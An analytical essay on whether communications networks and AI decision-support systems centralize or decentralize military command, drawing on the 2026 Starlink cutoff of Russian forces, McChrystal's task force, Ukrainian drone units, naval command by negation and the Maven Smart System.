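On January 27, a Russian drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in Ukraine's Kharkiv region and killed six people. By January 31, Ukraine had blocked terminals moving faster than 90 kilometers an hour to stop drones from using the service. On February 2, its defense minister announced that only registered terminals would keep working. SpaceX cut off the others on February 5, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), a report from the Polish research center OSW. Russian military bloggers described chaos, and one posted a video of soldiers using their disconnected terminal as a lunch table.

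Ukrainian forces attacked in the southeast on February 8 and 9. They retook 201 square kilometers between February 11 and 15, the most in so short a time since June 2023, according to AFP's analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, in BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026). But Ukraine and independent analysts had considered only 72 of those square kilometers Russian-controlled, and Moscow merely claimed the other 129. The Insider puts the gain at a more conservative 49 square kilometers, for sectors south of Zaporizhzhia and north of the town of Huliaipole. Ukraine clearly advanced, but much of the difference between these figures depends on who held the land beforehand.

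The drop in Russian attacks after February 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 engagements that day and no more than 200 on any day from February 2 to 8, but the average for January and February was about 180 a day. February 1 was therefore unusually violent, and the week after it was fairly ordinary. The drop also came three days before SpaceX cut off the terminals, when only the speed limit was in force.

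Maps of the front are more useful than the count of attacks. *Starlink Surprise* (Ryan, 2026) cites an ISW finding that Russian advances in two southern sectors had largely stopped since February 8. Across the whole front, Russia's weekly gains fell from 90 square kilometers at the end of January to 53, then 28, then 21, according to figures in *Moscow's territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia's invasion* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026). But Novaya Gazeta Europe later reported that Russian gains had been shrinking since November 2025, so the Starlink cutoff can't explain the whole decline.

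### Whether remote direction left them helpless

Axe thinks the Russians suffered because their junior leaders couldn't act alone. He writes that assault groups got lost without Starlink. In one case, most of a platoon rode in an unarmored truck into the path of the Ukrainian counterattack near Huliaipole, and as many as 15 men died. He concludes that only mission command is "foolproof" when communications fail, and that the retreat shows the Russians hadn't mastered it.

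Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. Ukraine had moved troops to the southeast from the area around the city of Pokrovsk, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Feb. 16-20, 2026* (2026). A Ukrainian analyst noted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia spent two months advancing in Zaporizhzhia Oblast* that the Russian units they attacked had already been weakening through two months of offensive fighting. Fresh troops can push back tired ones even when both sides' communications work. A senior NATO official quoted by Interfax-Ukraine credited the cutoff with "at least some" of the Ukrainian successes, so other causes may also have contributed. The Ukrainian advance slowed in its second week, after Russia brought in reinforcements.

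Russian troops kept advancing elsewhere, although they had lost Starlink there too. On February 10, OSW described gains southeast of Sloviansk, north of Pokrovsk and in the cities of Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk. Some of these may date from before the cutoff, but a week later the Russians were still advancing in Myrnohrad, next to Pokrovsk, and had taken almost all of it. If remote direction had left the whole army unable to act without it, these attacks should have stopped as well.

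Russian units also used the messaging app Telegram to send coordinates, share drone video and organize air defense. Russia's internet regulator began slowing it down on February 10, and Axe treats the slowdown and the loss of Starlink as joint causes of the damage. But Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, reports that the authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone. Telegram also needs an internet connection, which many units had just lost. The loss of Starlink may therefore have caused much of the damage that people blamed on the Telegram slowdown.

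Along with instructions, the cutoff took away gunners' drone video and, for some units, the ground robots that brought them food and ammunition. Troops can't hit targets they can't see, so a Russian attack could fail for lack of reconnaissance and artillery even if its leaders had plenty of initiative.

Eight months later, in October 2026, restrictions hit Ukraine's own use of Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Sources cited by Western media blamed the Trump administration. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometers an hour on October 14, and above 60 to 80 the next day. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71 percent below the previous month's average. Because the limit depended on speed, it mainly affected drones in flight,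 not the terminals at command posts, and commanders could still talk to their infantry. The figure covers a single day and comes from an open-source project, but it suggests that losing drones can do great damage by itself.

Starlink also didn't create centralized command in the Russian army. About 18 months into the full-scale invasion, Jan Kallberg described in an article for CEPA intercepted messages in which Russian commanders micromanaged their units with "directions, threats and cursing." Ukraine first detected Russian forces using Starlink at the front around the same time or slightly later, in late 2023.

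Starlink may have made recruits more dependent on their commanders. A commander who can steer them by video can send them into an attack before they have learned to find their own way. Garicano's model also predicts that people will get less training when they can easily ask for answers, but it leaves out the harm done when they can't ask.

Axe's evidence is most convincing for the recruits who relied on video to navigate. Some apparently got lost without it, and their dependence put them in danger. But many had only just arrived at the front, so they may never have had the skills to lose. Their failure is better evidence that video can substitute for training than that it destroys initiative in experienced leaders. A comparison with neighboring groups under sergeants who knew the ground would help.

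### Looking for another link

Russia responded mainly by trying to restore its communications. On February 9, four days after the cutoff, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister said the Russians had begun mass deliveries of terminals for their own Yamal and Express satellites. Soldiers complained that the Yamal dish was large and expensive, lost its signal in wind or snow, and could do little more than send a message. Many units went back to radios, field telephones and fiber-optic cable.

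Losing internet access reduced how closely Russian commanders could direct their troops. A Ukrainian military expert told The Insider that almost "every trench" had previously been on the same information network. He expected only the higher levels of command to get full internet access back soon, leaving the rest with voice messages. By Ukrainian estimates, rebuilding the Russian command chains would take up to six months. Kolomychenko expected slower communications and worse coordination, but not the collapse of Russian command.

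Later evidence suggests a lasting handicap for Russian forces. ISW recorded net Ukrainian gains of about 33 square kilometers from February 14 to 20 and 57 the following week, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine regains more ground than it loses in February*. In April, Russian forces lost a net 116 square kilometers. ISW listed the Starlink ban, Ukrainian counterattacks and the block on Telegram as possible causes.

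In June, ISW cited a Ukrainian commander who said the Russians had used two types of strike drone less often since February. They had now resumed launching them, but over shorter distances, according to the Ukrainian news report *Потеря Starlink для россиян играет на руку Украине* (24 Канал).

Russia has also been building Rassvet, its own equivalent of Starlink. The second batch of satellites apparently failed to reach its intended altitude (Bern, 2026, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026*). By November, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was already using the network for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

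This evidence concerns equipment and territory, so it leaves open whether Russian lieutenants began making more decisions while their commanders couldn't watch them. They may have had to, since a commander can't guide soldiers by radio around a ditch he can't see. Or their commanders may have ordered fewer attacks that needed close guidance. Interviews with prisoners or intercepted orders from before and after February could help show which happened.

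### Headquarters that give themselves away

The return to radio created another danger, because the enemy can locate a transmitter by its signal. Two receivers in different places each measure the direction the signal comes from, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. A short message may escape notice, but a headquarters that questions and corrects its units all day gives the enemy many more chances to find it. The volume of traffic also suggests that someone important is there, and the heat and noise from generators can help the enemy find the site.

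Kallberg cites a tally of Russian officers confirmed killed by that stage of the war: six generals, 72 colonels, 176 lieutenant colonels and 349 majors. He believes that most of them died when Ukraine found and destroyed their command posts, though he gives no breakdown. A regimental command post usually holds 12 to 15 officers, so one strike can kill most of the regiment's decision-makers. Some Russian regiments were on their third or fourth set of leaders. Such a strike is especially hard on subordinates who have learned to wait for instructions, because there may be nobody left to send them.

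Kallberg thinks splitting a command post into smaller ones doesn't solve the problem, because it just gives the enemy more targets. He wants NATO commanders to explain their intent beforehand and then keep radio silence, as submarine crews do.

The type of link matters as well as the amount of traffic. Ryan notes that Starlink is harder to jam or intercept, so it probably let Russian commanders direct their units at less risk. After the cutoff, most command posts stayed in touch through radio stations that the Ukrainians monitored, according to one Russian war correspondent. The replacement satellite dishes were so large that Ukrainian forces could use them to locate company and battalion headquarters, and Russian soldiers complained that the dishes showed everyone where to shoot.

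Some Russians gave away their positions while trying to get Starlink back. A Ukrainian hacker group set up fake services on Telegram that offered to register their terminals. The group collected the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals, and the Russians paid it almost $6,000.

Some centralized command remains practical despite the risk of detection. A general in another country is out of range of most weapons, and a colonel with a field telephone or fiber-optic cable can micromanage a dug-in company while giving off hardly any signal. But soldiers have to lay the cable, and shellfire can cut it. A company that leaves its trenches to attack soon outruns the cable, and its captain then has to either risk detection by using the radio or decide alone.

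## When networks move decisions downward

The theorists of network-centric warfare wanted captains to make their own decisions even when communications with headquarters were working. Headquarters would use the network to share what it knew, then let the captains decide how to fight. If senior commanders can show that restraint, decisions move up the chain of command because of how armies use networks, not because of the networks themselves.

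### Power to the edge

The four tenets of network-centric warfare included self-synchronization but didn't describe an organization that could practice it. *Power to the Edge* (Alberts and Hayes, 2003) proposed one, the "edge organization," in which people share information widely, deal mostly with their peers and are free to do what makes sense.

In a traditional force, someone with information has to know who needs it and send it to them. In an edge organization, they post it on the network, and people look up what they need. Commanders still decide an operation's purpose, allocate resources and set the rules of engagement. Alberts and Hayes expected orderly behavior to follow from those starting conditions, without a layer of officers checking everyone against a plan.

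They wrote that self-synchronization requires people to understand the commander's intent in the same way, have good information and a shared awareness of the situation, be competent at every level, and trust one another and their equipment. Better communication links mainly improve the information. The book's historical example is the British fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, which had only signal flags to communicate with.

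Alberts and Hayes also surveyed the command methods of successful 20th-century forces, and their findings give their critics some support. In the Second World War, Soviet headquarters issued detailed orders on a regular schedule, partly because poor communications ruled out anything quicker. As their communications and troops improved during the Cold War, they could intervene when a threat or opportunity appeared. German corps commanders in the Second World War had enormous discretion, but Alberts and Hayes call such freedom very rare since the telegraph and radio let senior commanders stay in touch. They add that Israeli commanders thought the German model was the most successful in history but kept the power to intervene because they feared losing control of key engagements.

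The book has little evidence that edge organizations perform better, and Alberts and Hayes wrote that a rigorous comparison would have to wait. They granted that hierarchies can do very well at familiar tasks, but expected edge organizations to do better at unfamiliar ones because more people could contribute what they knew. They also cited computer models in which removing leaders disrupted a decentralized network less than a centralized one.

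Scott (2006), a Stanford sociologist, objected in *Organizing on the Edge* that the chain of command is less about who makes a decision than about who answers for it. Pentagon officials who have to explain an action to Congress may not be sympathetic if they had no say in it. Scott also thought that military incentives rewarded obedience and "keeping one's head down." If so, better-informed juniors would still have good reason not to act. Alberts and Hayes had expected accountability to get easier because everyone would understand the situation and the rules better. But access to the shared information also makes it harder for a general to say he didn't know what was happening.

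### McChrystal's raids

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the US special operations task force in Iraq in 2003 and later described its reorganization in his book *Team of Teams*. His publisher, Penguin Random House, describes the method as centralized communication combined with decentralized authority. McChrystal began with a daily update among about 50 top leaders, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes 90-minute video briefings open to everyone in the command, about 7,500 people.

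McChrystal called his part "eyes on, hands off." As long as subordinates told him fully what they were doing, he only observed, according to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book. He and his fellow leaders had expected to trade some quality for speed, because they thought their own decisions were better, but they came to believe that quality had risen too.

In an interview reprinted by the blog Isegoria, McChrystal said that "you can't centralize ten raids a night." His best reason is that one raid led to the next. A team might capture someone, learn from him about a second man, and find a third the same night, when nobody had heard of the last two at dusk. If a general had to approve each raid, the next target could escape while he was asleep or busy. The number of raids alone doesn't rule out central approval, since a general who spent ten minutes on each could approve ten in under two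 hours.

McChrystal also doubted that watching a unit was enough to understand it. In *General Stanley McChrystal*, a book excerpt, McChrystal (2015) recommends visiting units and sending them the main questions beforehand. On one visit, a unit boasted of more than 250 Iraqi informants. When his intelligence officer asked about the best one, the unit admitted that this person was new and unproven. The question gave the generals a more accurate picture without taking a decision away from anyone.

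All this is a commander's assessment of his own command, and the best-known outside research depends heavily on the same people. *Military Innovation in War* (Shultz 2016) drew on memoirs and interviews with several of the task force's leaders, and *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz 2018) again quotes them at length. The number of raids is firmer evidence, rising from four a month in October 2003 to 18 in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

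Shultz dates the main reorganization to the last two of those years. Raids grew by about 16 percent a month before it and 12 percent a month during it, so something else was already speeding the task force up, though fast growth is easier from such a small base. The reorganization also brought in analysts from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI, who could have produced many more targets even if McChrystal had approved every raid himself.

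More raids did not immediately reduce the violence. Violent incidents in Iraq peaked at nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007, a year after the task force reached 300 raids a month. They fell below 200 a week by the end of 2009. Shultz credits the raids with breaking up al-Qaeda's networks, but he also lists a new counterinsurgency strategy, 30,000 extra troops and the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda, as causes of the decline.

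Scrum Inc., a consultancy, summarizes interviews with former members of interagency teams that hunted high-value targets. The interviewees credited their success above all to access to the most senior decision-makers, which let them bypass several layers of mid-level approval. This access evidently helped the teams do their work, though they still needed approval from the top.

McChrystal's openness also had drawbacks. According to a review in War on the Rocks, his career ended after members of his team behaved indiscreetly in front of a *Rolling Stone* reporter, and organizations with less loyal members probably could not share so much.

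### Drones that belong to the company

Ukrainian gunners have watched their shells land by joining a Google Meet call, where the drone operator shares footage from the device that controls the drone (Defense One, 2023). Headquarters doesn't have to relay the footage, but it can watch too. Defense One (2024) reported that multiple drone feeds were streaming into Ukrainian operations rooms.

In *Decentralize or Defeat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Jared Martin, a US Army veteran and former intelligence analyst, describes how software called Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva links drone video, target data and the positions of friendly units. Platoons and companies use the software to find a target, hit it and check the damage within minutes, without sending a request through higher headquarters.

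Price is one reason small drones can move decisions downward. An American MQ-9 Reaper costs about $30 million, so senior headquarters ration its flights and units compete for them. Martin puts the price of a higher-end Ukrainian small drone at roughly $2,000. A company that owns several doesn't have to ask for one, and it sees the video first.

*Drone Warfare And Officer Training* describes a Ukrainian squad leader who observes several square miles and may direct strikes 10 to 15 kilometers away. It adds that formal authority to strike remains within the hierarchy, a less radical claim than Martin's. Both accounts could be right if commanders give drone teams standing permission to hit certain targets in their own area. The range of the weapons already encourages splitting responsibility this way. The Australian Army Research Centre gives companies a reach of 15 kilometers, brigades 40, and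 divisions 90 to 120.

Martin wants the US Army to decentralize, and he doesn't count how many Ukrainian strikes happen without involving a headquarters. Others would not push authority down as far. Jack Watling of the British defense institute RUSI wants planners to give more authority to brigades, Defense One (2025) reports, and a brigade is still several levels above a platoon. Ukraine has also been adding corps above its brigades. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* discusses where the earlier, brigade-only model failed.

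### Orders to retake lost positions

Other Ukrainian officers describe a much more centralized army. The Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine’s fate hangs in the balance, ‘Soviet’ command culture damages war* draws on interviews with nine commanders, from company to brigade level. Several said that whenever they reported losing a position, they were soon ordered to retake it, even when they had nobody fit to send. Such a position may hold only four soldiers, so headquarters far above were deciding where so few soldiers should fight.

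In the Kharkiv counteroffensive of 2022, junior Ukrainian commanders exploited gaps in the Russian lines without waiting for approval. The journalist David Kirichenko, writing for CEPA, says older habits returned after the front stabilized. He quotes an artillery officer who has to justify extra rounds with extensive paperwork. Anatolii Kozel, who commanded a brigade for eight months in 2024, said that superiors replaced commanders who said an order was wrong.

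Live video explains little of this, because the senior commanders in these accounts often had too little information. Their subordinates hid losses from them. One company commander, known as Veter, sent four men to reinforce a position that supposedly held four defenders. They found two, one of them too badly wounded to walk. Soldiers have told DeepState, a public mapping project, that they learned of neighboring units' movements from its website rather than from their own command.

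Fear of the next order encourages commanders to lie. Bohdan Krotevych, a former chief of staff of the Azov Brigade, tried to report a position that artillery had destroyed, and a senior officer asked him to wait a day or more. The officer's sector had already reported losing 25 positions, compared with a neighbor's 20, and he was afraid of looking worse. Ukraine's General Staff denies that it punishes commanders simply for losing positions but says it may investigate those who conceal a loss. Some of the commanders have grievances, though they agree on many points. The army demoted Kozel after he criticized it in 2023 and sent Veter away for training after he argued with his superior.

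### Who knows, who decides and who is blamed

These accounts concern the same army in the same years, with the same software available, but the decisions they describe differ in three ways.

| | Hitting a target near the front | Giving up a position |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The drone team and the gunners, and often a headquarters | The unit on the spot, while headquarters may get late or false reports |
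| Who has authority to act | Platoons and companies, within limits from above | Headquarters above the brigade |
| Who is blamed for an error | Probably nobody, if it costs one cheap drone | The commander who lost the ground, by officers' accounts |

Network-centric theory deals mostly with who has information. McChrystal also changed who had authority to act, by telling informed people that they could make decisions themselves. He could have broadcast the same briefing to 7,500 people and still required his own approval for every raid.

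Blame can undo a change in the other two. Officers who expect to lose their jobs for losing a position have a reason to ask permission before leaving it, and their superiors have a reason to refuse. Aleksandr Svechin, the Russian regimental commander reprimanded in 1915 for withdrawing, later confronted his division commander about it. According to Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, he learned that the division commander approved of the withdrawal and that headquarters had written the rebuke largely to protect itself in a dispute with another formation.

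### Culture or equipment

Jan Kallberg, writing for CEPA, blames micromanagement on "culture, not kit." Four researchers quoted in RUSI's *The Russians’ kill-chain is improving* similarly call Russian leaders "culturally averse" to giving subordinates the context they need to use judgment. Alberts and Hayes report that during the Cold War, British officers in NATO wrote orders about a third as long as those of Americans in equivalent commands, with far fewer milestones and constraints. The two armies faced the same enemy with broadly similar radios, so habit and training probably account for most of the difference.

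Ukraine's army shows both centralized and decentralized command, which is a problem for any claim that equipment determines the pattern, and nearly as much of a problem for the claim that culture does. Defenders of the cultural explanation can answer that Ukraine has two cultures, one of Soviet-trained generals and another of younger officers who have spent their careers fighting Russia. Krotevych gives this some support when he says that Azov's leaders didn't pass impossible orders down to their battalions. But if culture can vary from one brigade to the next, it is hard to say in advance what it predicts. Culture also doesn't explain why centralization returned once the front stopped moving. Alberts and Hayes would have expected that, since they considered tight control better suited to static warfare.

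Others reply that equipment changes behavior within any culture. US Army doctrine endorses mission command, yet when the Army gave its commanders a live map of their soldiers, some began to interfere. A platoon leader at a 2017 training exercise told C4ISRNET that higher echelons had messaged his soldiers directly to ask, "Hey, why aren't you moving?" The map showed each soldier only as a dot. This is one officer's complaint, but it fits the Soviet shift from scheduled orders to irregular interventions, and Bloom and colleagues' finding that two kinds of software had opposite relationships with autonomy among firms in the same country. Conversely, when SpaceX cut off Russia's Starlink terminals, headquarters lost contact with forward units, according to CEPA's *Sound of Silence*, and so could not micromanage them.

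Physical limits also keep some work at higher levels, even when commanders want to delegate it. *Supporting command and control for land forces on a data rich battlefield* notes that fast, high-capacity links need more power than most tactical units can spare. A platoon can't analyze a whole division's sensor data, even though it can run its own drones.

Equipment better explains what changes when an army buys a new system. A new feed changes who can see and how easily they can interfere, and cheap drones gave lower-level units both surveillance and firepower even in an army with a strong Soviet inheritance. But one general may use a feed to give orders while another with the same feed holds back. That difference is better explained by who has the authority to decide and who is blamed when things go wrong. An army can also change these more easily than its culture, because it can put them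 in writing.

### Command by negation

In the 1980s, the US Navy developed a rule that lets a senior officer see everything but leaves decisions to subordinates. Radar aircraft, undersea listening arrays and satellites were threatening to overwhelm the officer commanding a group of ships with information. The Navy responded by giving his subordinates more autonomy, which better communications made possible.

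Under command by negation, the senior officer first sets out his intent and the limits on what subordinates may do. A ship's captain who sees a need to act then reports what he is about to do, adding "UNODIR" ("unless otherwise directed"), and goes ahead without waiting for approval. He keeps reporting and carries on unless his superior orders him to stop.

Command by negation differs most from asking permission when the link fails. A captain who needs permission then has to wait, while one under command by negation goes ahead within his limits. Acting alone is useful in battle, but it could be dangerous near a tense border, where an action that makes sense to one captain might start a war.

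Silence can mean that the superior agrees, that he hasn't read the report, or that it never arrived. An automatic receipt would rule out only the last. If the captain has to wait for the superior to confirm that he has read the report and doesn't object, the captain is asking permission again.

The general who received five and a half requests an hour, and took ten minutes over each, shows how this can go wrong. When his subordinates needed his permission, they waited two hours on average. If they instead give 15 minutes' notice and then act, they wait no longer than that, but if he reviews the reports in order, he finishes only about 12 percent of them before the action starts. If subordinates report in advance only the one plan an hour that carries unusual risk, he finishes 71 percent in time. He could do better in both cases by skipping reports about actions that are already too late to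 stop.

Decades of use at sea are good evidence that the rule is workable, but not that it produces better decisions than asking permission would. The steady reports it requires may also tempt a superior to interfere. McChrystal's "eyes on, hands off" was nearly the same arrangement, and it also relied on his restraint.

### Feeds, thresholds and dead radios

Of the other remedies, limiting who receives a feed has the best experimental support, though none of it comes from combat. In Bernstein's study of a Chinese factory, output rose when curtains hid the workers' methods from managers, who could still follow the results. Limits on sharing between equals can help too. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports an experiment with 1,620 people on problems in which an established answer had stopped being correct. A centralized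 network could help such groups find a new answer, because people at its edges couldn't pull one another toward the consensus. An army that shows everyone the same picture therefore risks spreading a mistake throughout the force.

When a force hides live video from people outside the fight, they can't use what they know to catch a mistake. During the strike on the hospital in Kunduz, people outside the fight knew that the building was a hospital, which the crew needed to know. A force could keep live video from its generals and still let a duty officer with the list of protected sites watch for strikes on those sites.

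With written thresholds for intervention, that duty officer would know when to speak. Headquarters might step in only if a strike endangers a protected site or a unit is about to cross a boundary. Alberts and Hayes describe a similar Israeli practice, in which senior commanders monitor the battle and intervene only in developments that their forces can't handle. No trial seems to have measured the results of such thresholds. A badly chosen threshold can also do harm, as does the paperwork that makes the Ukrainian artillery officer account for how many shells he fires, regardless of what he hits.

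The US Army responded to the messages in the 2017 exercise by revising its doctrine as well as its equipment. Major General Doug Crissman, who headed its Mission Command Center of Excellence, told C4ISRNET that leaders should apply the amount of control the situation requires. Few would disagree, but this leaves the amount to each leader's judgment, and the brigade commander who wanted to know why a dot had stopped moving probably thought he was applying the right amount.

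Many people support exercises with communications links cut, but there is little measured evidence for their benefits. Kallberg thinks armies could adopt leading by intent today, at little cost, by training differently. Roger McDermott, who edited Svechin's memoir, asks whether exercises test what happens when communications collapse and reports from the front contradict the digital picture. Exercises are at least good at exposing weaknesses. According to *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, NATO forces have repeatedly underperformed in exercises with Ukrainian participants, which suggests gaps in their doctrine for fighting against drones.

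Training without communications links would also let a commander learn which subordinates he can trust. On the night of August 29, 1915, Svechin's regiment had to withdraw while communications were down and his superiors had no clear picture of the front. His battalion commanders organized the withdrawal so well that he mostly watched, and the regiment reached its new line in good order.

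## Whether AI decision support centralizes military command

Live video and digital maps gave senior officers more to look at, but they and their staffs still had to make sense of it. A decision support system does part of that work by gathering, filtering and ranking information, or by proposing options, for a person who then decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces.

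### From the sensor to the strike order

Maven starts by merging data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Such systems combine drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents, which analysts used to consult on separate machines and sometimes on printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analyzing it.

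Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. When an officer picks a target, Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let officers ask questions in ordinary English. They also search thousands of detections for patterns and suggest courses of action.

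None of these steps determines who has to approve a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a version that passes requests through the chain of command for approval. But users of such systems can redesign the sequence of steps, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). An army could therefore use the same software to send every strike to a general for approval or to let battalions approve their own. *Beyond Targeting* adds that speeding up a process rarely helps much unless the army also changes who decides and who checks.

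### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters above a division. The corps developed the system through exercises that progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

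The comparison is between exercises and a war. When Probasco makes it, she doesn't explain how she measured performance or what jobs the 2,000 people did. Sources also disagree on the date. CSIS places the result in the 2023–24 exercises, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022. The hundredfold figure is therefore rough, though Maven probably did save a lot of labor, because it automates the fetching and copying that Cukor complained about.

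The figure also counts staff rather than decisions, so it is consistent with command becoming either more or less centralized. A brigade, with a staff of about 150, could make room for a 20-person cell and do work that once needed a far larger headquarters. Or a corps commander could keep that work and handle many more targets himself.

Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually choose or reject 1,000 targets an hour. A single general approving every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each, which would make the approval a formality. Twenty people dividing the work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision.

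### Maven at war

The United States used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counted more than 13,000 targets struck by April 6, or about 340 a day. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, military users used 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are fragments of text that language models process).

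DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He didn't name the tools, and he said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. The Washington Post, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Anthropic's Claude model suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Claude is one part of a larger system, according to Defense One's *Maven, evolved* (2026), which cautions against picturing a chatbot running the campaign.

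On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US officials told The New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish whether software had any part in choosing the target.

The campaign is weak evidence of up-creep, because American generals planned air campaigns centrally long before AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the standard 72-hour cycle, in which planners match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a qualified crew and tankers to refuel it. During the 2003 invasion, one of the two watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated because a couple of dozen newly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. AI could shorten the cycle enough for a general's change of mind to reach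 the pilots the next day, which would let him use his existing authority more often.

Maven has spread well beyond the top headquarters. All US combatant commands, which run operations by region or function, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Marine Corps tried Maven at all three of its expeditionary forces, its largest fighting formations, according to its *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*. An intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division has built its own tools inside Maven to track personnel and equipment, DefenseScoop reports.

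These figures measure access to the software and don't show which decisions its users are authorized to make. For example, a battalion can track its equipment in Maven without gaining the authority to strike targets.

### Two opposed predictions

Some officers have long regarded mission command as a "necessary evil", required only because headquarters couldn't keep pace with events. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a forecast from the 1990s that mission command would disappear once every company command had digital equipment. The argument for this view is stronger with AI than it was with radios or video, because AI could relieve the overload that forced leaders to delegate.

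The general who received five and a half strike requests an hour took ten minutes over each decision and kept people waiting two hours. If AI cut his time per decision to two minutes, the average wait would fall to about two and a half minutes, much less than the 20 minutes his six deputies needed. He would no longer have to delegate to get answers out in time. But systems like Maven also find targets, which adds requests. If requests rose to 29 an hour, the average wait would climb back to an hour.

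The opposite prediction is that AI will give junior leaders analysis that once required a large staff. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose squads combine soldiers with autonomous vehicles. A captain with three people to help her could ask software, instead of brigade, which roads the enemy has mined or which guns are in range. In July 2026 the Army tested part of this idea in the California desert, where a small-unit leader followed his unit's advance on his own device, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

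In Garicano's model, decisions move up the hierarchy when communication becomes easier and down when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. The same AI function can have either effect, depending on who uses it.

| What the AI does | If the general has it (cheaper communication) | If the captain has it (cheaper knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes reports | He grasps a distant unit's problem sooner, so it costs less to ask him | She learns what other units know without asking him |
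| Ranks targets | He can approve more of them in an hour | She can choose one without a targeting staff |
| Proposes options | He can direct more units | She gets plans that used to need a staff |

If AI halved both the effort of learning an answer and the effort of asking someone else for it, decisions would stay at the same level of command. According to DefenseScoop, the Marine Corps now requires units to file situation reports through an app inside Maven, which mostly makes communication easier. Other tools, such as a device that shows a squad leader where the enemy is, mostly make it easier to learn the answer directly. Armies are buying both kinds of technology at once, as they did with earlier networks.

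### Condensing upward, distilling downward

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want an army to choose deliberately whether AI centralizes or decentralizes command. They think it should give headquarters and front-line units different amounts of information, sending detailed data up and short, relevant guidance down. They cite research in which people's decisions improved with more information up to a point and then got worse.

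Their scheme has two steps. Condensation turns raw material such as drone footage and written reports into organized data, for instance a database linking people, places and supplies. Distillation then turns those data into something a particular person can act on. A division might get a pattern of enemy movements across its front, while a platoon might get a warning about one ravine.

Matei and Reed illustrate this with a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut. His screen shows a suspected armored column three kilometers away and heat signatures suggesting that people have left the vehicles. The AI infers that this may be an artillery staging point. The captain requests a strike without watching the full video, and the ravine "flashes white." Matei and Reed present this as freedom from overload. But people had also labeled the convoy in Uruzgan as hostile, and a captain who saw only that label could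 not have noticed the civilians.

The scheme also gives headquarters a much richer picture, which is what first tempted generals to intervene. Matei and Reed acknowledge that such visibility can tempt leaders "to hover over every tactical decision." They answer that armies should integrate AI carefully, which relies on generals to restrain themselves. Their paper proposes the scheme but does not test it.

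### The same adviser for everyone

AI could also make decisions more alike even if commanders at each level still make their own. In the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint*, Theo Lipsky thinks that if they all consult the same AI, they risk centralization "not at the top, but within an imperfect model."

Lipsky takes his title from Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer in the Crimean War and concluded that generals mostly imagine the battles they claim to direct. Tolstoy compared Napoleon to a child in a carriage who holds a couple of strings and thinks he is driving. Lipsky worries that AI has the same weakness, since it extends familiar patterns and sounds confident when it is wrong. He admits that human officers also panic at enemies who aren't there, but he argues that a lieutenant may find it harder to contradict a machine with a reputation for genius.

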